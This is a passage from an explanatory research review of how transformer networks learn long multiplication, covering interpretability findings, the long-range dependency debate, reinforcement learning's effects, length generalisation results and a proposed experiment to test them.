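The researchers then trained a network of the same small size using a technique that co-author Yuntian Deng had helped develop. At first, the training examples included the partial products and running sums. For 12 × 34, the steps would be 48 + 360, with a running sum of 408. After each pass through the data, the researchers removed eight more tokens from the start of these steps, until only the problem and the answer remained. The finished network got all 1,000 test problems right without writing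 any steps.

To see how, Bai and colleagues focused on the total of each column, including the carry:

total = sum of the column's digit products + carry from the previous column

A column's total, including the carry into it, gives both the digit to write and the next carry. In the hundreds column of 347 × 86, for example, the total is 58, so the digit is 8 and the carry is 5. The researchers could read these totals from the successful network's internal values far more accurately than from the failed one's. They also changed one digit of an operand at a time and measured the effect on each digit of the answer. In the successful network, the changes affected the digits they should. In the failed one, some of the expected effects on the middle digits were missing.

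The attention patterns showed where the partial products came from. At each position, a head in the first layer attended to one digit from each operand, and the network stored information about that pair at that position. When the network wrote a digit of the answer, heads in the second layer collected the pairs for that column from the earlier positions. For the hundreds digit of 347 × 86, the same scheme would collect 3 × 6 and 4 × 8, along with the pairs that determine the carry.

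The network combines the right digit pairs for every column, even in problems it has never seen. This is very different from relying on a set of hints about the answer's size and remainders. But Bai and colleagues tested only 4×4 problems, so they haven't shown that the network learned an algorithm in the full sense, which would work for numbers of any length. They also describe their account of the network as partial.

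In the network's last layer, the representations of the ten digits form the corners of a prism with a pentagon at each end, one for even digits and one for odd. If noise shifted a digit around its pentagon without moving it to the other one, a wrong digit would still be even when the right one was even. Bolton and colleagues found this pattern in most of Qwen3.5-2B's wrong tens digits. The prism may help to explain the pattern, but this is speculative because no one has shown that Qwen represents digits in the same way.

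### Is distance between digits the problem?

Bai and colleagues concluded that ordinary training fails because it doesn't teach the network to combine digits that are far apart, known as a long-range dependency. To test this, they added a second training goal. At every digit of the answer, a simple readout from the second layer had to predict the column total:

training loss = usual loss + λ × average squared error in the column totals

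Here λ is the weight on the second goal. With this change, the two-layer network reached 99% accuracy without any written steps in its training data. The network therefore had enough capacity for the task, and its earlier failure came from how it was trained.

The result is less conclusive about the effect of distance between digits. The extra goal gives the network the correct intermediate result for every column. That could help with any task that has hidden intermediate steps, even if all the relevant digits were close together. The claim that scale doesn't help is also doubtful, since Bai and colleagues themselves cite a 2-billion-parameter model that reached 95% accuracy after fine-tuning.

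Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, rejects the diagnosis, arguing that the long-range dependency comes from how researchers present the problem, because each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring digits. The paper sets out two binary numbers as a grid, where each cell contains the product of one digit from each number. A small network then applies the same local rule to every cell repeatedly. The values move diagonally into the first column, which adds them up and passes on the carries.

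This network has only 321 adjustable parameters and was trained on numbers of two to six binary digits. It made no mistakes on any test, up to numbers of 4,096 binary digits (50 random pairs at each of the longer lengths). This shows that a learned local rule can be enough for the adding and carrying in binary multiplication, even for numbers much longer than those in its training.

But the grid makes the network's task much easier. It already contains every digit product, so the network never has to multiply, and its layout lets a simple diagonal movement align the products. Training also supplied the correct next state of the grid at each step, while the failed networks in the study by Bai and colleagues were trained only on final answers. Binary digits also make the carries simpler, and Wei acknowledges that decimal multiplication might need a more elaborate encoding.

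The two papers disagree less than Wei's title suggests. Wei accepts that the dependency is real for a transformer (the type of network behind almost all large language models) that reads the numbers as a single line of text, which is the case Bai and colleagues studied. The leading digit can depend on the units digits in any layout, as in 316 × 316 and 317 × 317. Wei's network still has to carry that information across the grid, but it does so in many small steps, which Wei doesn't count as a long-range dependency.

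A written trace has some of the same advantage, because it replaces one large calculation with many small ones. But the trace is a line of text, so the digits needed for the next step may be hundreds of tokens apart. A model has to find them by attention, whereas Wei's network finds them in the next cell. This is consistent with the wrong digits and shifts that Li and colleagues found in written multiplications.

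Wei also trained transformers on the grid. They reportedly learned to predict a single step perfectly but failed when they had to apply the step repeatedly on grids larger than those in training. Wei attributes this failure to attention weights that change with the size of the grid, which resembles Raju and Netrapalli's explanation of errors in long calculations. If this explanation is right, a network can perform each step perfectly on short problems and still fail at the same step on longer ones.

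We should be cautious about this result, however. The transformers were tiny, and the paper reports the same perfect single-step score for a network that processes each cell in isolation, which couldn't have learned a rule that depends on neighbouring cells. If many of the training steps came after the calculation was finished, when the correct move is to change nothing, that could explain a high score but not a perfect one.

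### What does reinforcement learning change inside?

None of these experiments was done on a reasoning model. Several recent studies compare networks before and after reinforcement learning, but none covers long multiplication.

The most detailed study is *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* by Du, Tang and colleagues (2026). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems and compared 13 saved copies of it using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal values into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They used the same list for every copy to see which features became stronger or weaker.

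The changes were small, and about ten features accounted for most of them. The strengthened features were active on arithmetic operators, mathematical formatting and the breaks between steps, while the weakened ones had more to do with the content of the problems. When the researchers artificially added the strengthened features to the original model, the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as after reinforcement learning (17.5%). Accuracy changed much less when the researchers scored answers regardless of format, so most of this gain came from presenting answers properly.

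Training for 2,000 more steps improved the reasoning somewhat, raising accuracy regardless of format from 30.0% to 40.8%. The researchers also found a small set of arithmetic features whose removal substantially lowered the model's accuracy. But adding those features to the original model recovered only a small part of the gain from reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest that reasoning depends on a calculation the model has to sustain over time, which a fixed change to its internal values can't supply.

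This doesn't tell us whether the trained model multiplies digits differently. Du and colleagues built their list of features from the last token of each prompt, before the model had written any working, so the list could easily miss a change in how the network produces the 42 in 7 × 6 = 42 halfway through a trace.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports attention heads that hardly mattered in the original model but became critical after training on mathematics, partly through reinforcement learning. This suggests a larger reorganisation than Du and colleagues saw. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) finds stronger and more varied activity inside models of up to 7 billion parameters. Neither finding shows that a model has replaced its heuristics with a procedure, because the newly important heads could be keeping track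 of the steps, and the stronger activity could come from the same heuristics.

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) studies small models trained to play noughts and crosses. Reinforcement learning changed which features dominated in the middle of the network but neither added nor removed information about the game. The researchers note that their measurements would miss any circuit that exists only while the model is writing its reasoning, which is when a reasoning-trained model does its arithmetic.

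A brief search found no study that compares a model's multiplication circuit before and after reinforcement learning. The comparison seems feasible with open models. Researchers could give the original and trained versions of a model the same column multiplication, cut off just before the next digit product, and use the method of Nikankin and colleagues to see which neurons produce the result. If both versions relied on the same neurons but the trained one completed many more long products, its improvement would have to come from how it organises the steps. If the trained version used a different circuit that also worked on digit combinations the original got wrong, reinforcement learning would have changed how the model multiplies digits.

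## Does reinforcement learning teach a procedure that works at any length?

Researchers have tested models trained with reinforcement learning on numbers longer than those in training. If the training produces a general procedure, accuracy shouldn't drop suddenly just past the trained lengths. Researchers haven't yet looked inside a network to see whether reinforcement learning changes how it multiplies.

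### How rewarding answers can favour careful working

Suppose a model writes out every partial product in 10% of its attempts, and gets 90% of those right. In its other attempts it takes a shortcut that gives the right answer 5% of the time. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the reward depends only on the final answer: the developer keeps the attempts that got it right and trains the model to imitate them. Out of 1,000 attempts, the developer keeps 90 that write out every partial product and 45 that use the shortcut. The full method now makes up two-thirds of what the model imitates. After a second round, it makes up about 97%.

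Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, produced this effect in small networks trained from scratch on 4×4, 5×5 or 7×7 problems. Some training examples contained the full school method, and the rest gave only the problem and its answer. When only 10% or 25% of the examples included the working, networks that always chose the most probable token tended to answer immediately, so they got almost nothing right. When they instead sampled tokens according to their probabilities, some networks wrote out the working about as often as it appeared in the training examples, and they were right when they did. Reinforcement learning made answers with the working more common and raised accuracy from about 0% to 100%.

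Reinforcement learning failed in the hardest case, 7×7 problems where only 10% of the examples showed the working. None of the three networks there had learned the written method, so reinforcement learning had nothing to strengthen. The researchers also trained each network on a single length, so the experiment shows that rewards can make a network use a method it has already learned more often, but not whether that method works on longer numbers.

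### Where the reward stops helping

Shortcuts work much more often on short numbers. If the shortcut in the example above were right 85% of the time and full working were right 95% of the time, one round of training would raise the share of full working only from 10% to 11%. Even a small penalty for long answers could cancel the advantage of full working.

The reward also has little effect once a model is reliable at the trained length, so training on four-digit numbers does little to remove the rare slips that matter at 20 digits. A model with a slip rate of 0.001 gets about 97% of 4×4 products right. If it attempts each problem eight times, all eight attempts are right for about 77% of the problems, and the model learns nothing from those problems because every advantage is zero. The same slip rate would make 55% of 20×20 products wrong.

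Very hard problems teach the model nothing either, because all its attempts are wrong. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, derive a formula that covers both cases for a simplified network. If r is roughly the reliability of a single step and a problem takes L steps, then

learning signal ∝ r^L × (1 − r).

The signal is weak when the model almost never finishes a problem correctly, because r^L is close to zero, and when it almost never makes a mistake, because 1 − r is close to zero. For a long problem, the signal is strongest when the model succeeds on a little over a third of its attempts.

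### Training on some lengths and testing on others

In the most direct test so far, Huang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base, to multiply two n-digit numbers, rewarding only exact answers. They trained each model on one length at a time, then tested it on 200 new problems at each of several lengths.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model exceeded 90% accuracy within 100 training steps on three-digit or four-digit numbers, and also did well at neighbouring lengths. When it was trained only on five-digit numbers, its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps. The 4-billion-parameter model learned to multiply four-, five- and six-digit numbers, and generalised to lengths from three to nine digits. Both models did much worse on substantially longer numbers.

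The larger model succeeded at nine digits after training on six or fewer, which is good evidence that it learned something that isn't tied to one length. Its sharp fall in accuracy beyond nine digits is harder to explain, because with a constant error rate per operation, a model that scored 95% at six digits would still score about 81% at 12. The researchers penalised overlong answers and capped the larger model's at 8,192 tokens, but at ten tokens per operation a 12×12 problem needs only about 2,900, so the cap alone probably isn't the cause. The penalty could still have made the model more likely to skip steps.

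A second experiment mixed problems of several lengths. When the gaps between lengths were small, as in a mixture of every length from three to nine digits, the models learned them from shortest to longest, and accuracy on each length began to climb soon after the one before. Even the longest reached what the researchers call "non-trivial" accuracy. When the gaps were larger, as with 4, 10 and 18 digits, progress on the middle length stalled for a long time and accuracy on the longest stayed at zero.

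Practice on six-digit numbers helps a lot with seven, which suggests that the models don't learn a separate method for each length. In Huang and colleagues' theory, the network can already perform every operation, and training only teaches it to find the right one in the prompt at each step. The same skill serves every length, but it has to be more precise on longer problems because there are more wrong items to attend to. A single procedure could therefore transfer to nearby lengths and still fail on much longer ones. This fits the errors Li and colleagues found, where models mostly picked the wrong digit or shift, though Huang and colleagues scored only final answers and don't report which steps failed.

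### SkillFactory

*SkillFactory* (Sprague, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports average multiplication accuracy of 29.8% for the original Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, 24.4% after reinforcement learning alone, and 35.0% or 37.1% when fine-tuning on certain reasoning traces came before reinforcement learning. Wizwand's leaderboard *Arithmetic Reasoning on Long Multiplication 2,3,4,5-digit (OOD)* repeats these figures. "OOD" ("out of distribution") here means that the models hadn't trained on multiplication problems at all, not that the test numbers were longer than those in training.

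Sprague and colleagues trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with the four basic operations to reach a target. The training puzzles had three numbers. For fine-tuning, each model attempted puzzles and judged its own attempts. The researchers kept the accurate judgements and arranged them into traces that could include failed attempts but always ended in a correct one. The aim was to teach the model to check and retry without help from a stronger model. For comparison, they also fine-tuned models on traces from DeepSeek-R1. Both versions then went through reinforcement learning on more puzzles.

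The averages hide large differences between lengths:

| Model and training | 2×2 | 3×3 | 4×4 | 5×5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, original | 75.7% | 36.1% | 6.5% | 0.7% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 81.5% | 14.5% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| Own rearranged traces first | 93.9% | 38.0% | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| R1 traces first | 91.5% | 46.6% | 9.9% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 96.5% | 76.2% | 20.3% | 4.6% |
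| Reinforcement learning only | 91.7% | 19.1% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Own rearranged traces first | 98.0% | 80.4% | 26.9% | 2.9% |
| R1 traces first | 99.7% | 82.5% | 61.9% | 25.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B, original | 75.1% | 70.7% | 41.0% | 21.6% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 99.4% | 95.7% | 74.3% | 50.2% |
| Own rearranged traces first | 99.7% | 94.2% | 79.1% | 52.4% |
| R1 traces first | 99.9% | 94.8% | 84.3% | 59.7% |

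Most of the 1.5B model's gain from its own rearranged traces came from two-digit problems. Its improvement at 3×3, from 36.1% to 38.0%, is too small to mean much. Sprague and colleagues give no error bars for multiplication, but the original model scored 39.8% at that length in a second evaluation they report. Two other methods of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning gave averages of 26.6% and 23.2%, both below the original model's.

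Reinforcement learning alone greatly lowered both Qwen models' accuracy on numbers of three or more digits, but raised Olmo's at every length. The Qwen models could probably still multiply, and much of their loss seems to come from writing too little. The 7B model's score on GSM8K's primary-school word problems fell from 80.7% to 5.7% after this training, which suggests that something had gone wrong with the way it wrote its answers. Sprague and colleagues found that models trained only with reinforcement learning tended to give short answers on unfamiliar tasks, either replying directly or producing degenerate text. When they made the 1.5B model continue with another attempt, its average on multiplication rose from 24.6% to 31.4%, slightly above the original model's.

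The R1 traces had a much larger effect on the 7B Qwen model. Fine-tuning on them raised its 5×5 accuracy from 4.6% to 17.1%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 25.7%, although both stages used only Countdown puzzles. This suggests that a model can learn useful working habits on one task and apply them to another, but it doesn't show that the model learned a general multiplication procedure. Even after reinforcement learning alone, Olmo's accuracy falls faster than the k² rule predicts. Olmo scored 95.7% at three digits, so a constant slip rate would give about 88% at five, but it scored 50.2%.

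Checking didn't transfer as well. The 1.5B model had learned to check its work in both three-number Countdown and three-digit multiplication, but its judgements of correct products were unreliable. Sprague and colleagues scored its judgements of its own answers with F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. For recognising correct answers, the model scored 0.96 on Countdown and 0.35 on multiplication.

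### Training on prescribed steps

Researchers can also choose the written procedure themselves and train a network to imitate it. Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, got the best results on much longer numbers this way. A Turing machine is a theoretical computer that makes one small change at a time to symbols on a tape. Hou and colleagues' network likewise rewrites its whole working at every step with a small change. To multiply 347 by 86 in this style, it would take one digit at a time from the end of 347:

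- 7 × 86 = 602: write 2, carry 60
- 4 × 86 + 60 = 404: write 4, carry 40
- 3 × 86 + 40 = 298: write 8, carry 29

Putting the last carry in front gives 29,842. After using a digit of the first number, the network drops it, so the next digit is always in the same place. This makes the right digit much easier to find in a long trace.

Hou and colleagues trained a network with 150 million parameters on numbers of up to 50 digits and tested it on 100-digit numbers. It got 97.1% of products right when multiplying these by one-digit numbers and 96.8% when multiplying them by three-digit numbers. The network used a special position encoding (the component that represents where each token is in the sequence), which restricted some attention heads to the nearest few tokens. During testing, it could attend only to the latest 500 tokens, so it could no longer use older lines of working.

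However, the second operand never grew, so the work at each step stayed the same and the number of steps grew only in proportion to the first operand. In n×n multiplication, both operands grow. Two 100-digit numbers could be multiplied using 100 multiplications by a single digit and 99 additions. Hou and colleagues also trained a network to add, and it reached 98% on 100-digit numbers. If each multiplication were right 97.1% of the time and each addition 98%, with independent errors, the final product would be right less than 1% of the time. Their work shows that a network can carry out a written procedure on numbers twice as long as those in training, but multiplying two numbers of that length would need far more reliable steps. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't robust in every task, and that its long, cumbersome traces may not be practical.

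Practising the steps separately isn't enough to make the whole procedure reliable. In *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, practising them first raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy from 13.5% to 42.1% when multiplying four- to six-digit numbers by a single digit. The model had scored at least 99% on each step, so if errors at those rates were independent, it should have got about 90% of the complete products right. The steps were evidently easier to do alone than in a long solution, although the final stage of training might also have made the model worse at them. The researchers didn't test the model on longer numbers.

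The choice of written steps matters a lot in very small networks. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, a network that tried to add as many as nine partial products at once got at most 11.2% of 1,000 test multiplications right. The paper proposes adding them two at a time, but doesn't test this. Replacing guesswork with digit-by-digit long division helped raise the network's accuracy on division by a single digit to 86.7%.

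At the end of its training, the same network got over 99% of additions right on numbers of up to three digits, but none of 486 four-digit additions. Its method split numbers into hundreds, tens and ones, so a four-digit number required a thousands term, which the network had never written. In Hou and colleagues' format, by contrast, a longer number only requires more repetitions of the same step. Tokenisation may also have contributed to the network's failure, because its tokeniser often stores a three-digit number as one token and splits four-digit numbers irregularly. The results come from a single training run.

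### New abilities or more reliable ones?

According to Huang and colleagues, some researchers think reinforcement learning mainly refines what a model can already do, while others report substantial gains beyond the original model's abilities. For arithmetic, which view is right depends partly on how one measures the original model's ability.

Tsilivis and colleagues' networks show why. Judged by their most probable answers, they went from being unable to multiply to multiplying perfectly. But some had already produced correct written solutions when sampling tokens at random, so reinforcement learning made an existing method more frequent. The five-digit failure in Huang and colleagues' experiment also suggests that a model needs some initial success. In Sprague and colleagues' test, the same 1.5B model got only 0.7% of 5×5 problems right. At that rate, only about one in 18 groups of eight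 attempts would contain a right answer. Because the two tests used different prompts and settings, this is a rough estimate of how often the reward could have taught the model anything.

The mixed-length training is better evidence for the other side. If the slip rate were constant, a model that gets 0.7% of 5×5 problems right would get about one 9×9 problem in 10 million right, too few to detect in any practical number of attempts. Yet training on a mixture of lengths gave non-trivial accuracy on nine-digit numbers, so it did much more than select answers that the original model would sometimes have produced anyway.

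Reinforcement learning could make a model much more accurate on long problems without teaching it a new method. If training lowered the model's slip rate from 1% to 0.1% and changed nothing else, its accuracy on 20×20 problems would rise from 0.03% to 45%. This would look like a new ability, although the model would be following the same procedure more reliably.

If a model already knows a general procedure and reinforcement learning makes it use that procedure instead of shortcuts, training has consolidated its written methods without teaching it a new skill. If training only makes the shortcuts more accurate, the model could score better on every trained length and still have no general procedure. Final answers alone aren't enough to distinguish these cases.

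### An experiment that would decide it

To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, researchers need to test the same open model before and after that training. Comparing o1 with GPT-4o, or R1 with DeepSeek-V3, isn't enough because each pair may differ in other ways. Researchers could train the model to multiply random numbers of three to eight digits, then test both versions at 8, 12, 16 and 24 digits with a generous token limit. Repeating the training several times would show how much the results vary by chance.

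A program would have to score every step in the traces, judging each line by the numbers the model used. If a trace for 347 × 86 wrongly gives the second partial product as 27,670 and adds it to 2,082 to get 29,752, the program should count one wrong partial product and one correct addition. It should also record where the model skipped lines, changed method or rejected a right result. At 16 digits, 200 full traces would contain about 100,000 elementary operations. Even an error rate of 0.001 per operation would produce about 100 errors, enough to see whether they were spread evenly or concentrated in a few kinds of step.

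The original model might not write out enough steps to score, so the researchers should also test both versions with the column method in the prompt. If the trained version still made fewer slips, training would have improved how well the model executes the method, not only its use of a procedure it could already carry out.

Huang and colleagues' experiment already has much of this design. They tested their models at lengths outside the training range and saved copies every 25 training steps, but they scored only the final answers. Scoring each step of the multiplication would help show whether a model had learned a general procedure. If it had, it would use the same written method and make errors at a roughly constant rate per step at 8, 12, 16 and 24 digits. A model that had only learned to handle the trained range would start skipping steps or changing method soon after eight digits.

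A third possibility is that the model follows the method but picks the wrong digit or shift more often as the numbers grow. To find out why, the researchers could train another copy on numbers of up to 16 digits. If its errors began to rise at about twice the length at which the first copy's did, the range of the training problems would be the likely cause. If they began to rise at about the same length, a limit in the network itself, such as attention noise, would be more likely.
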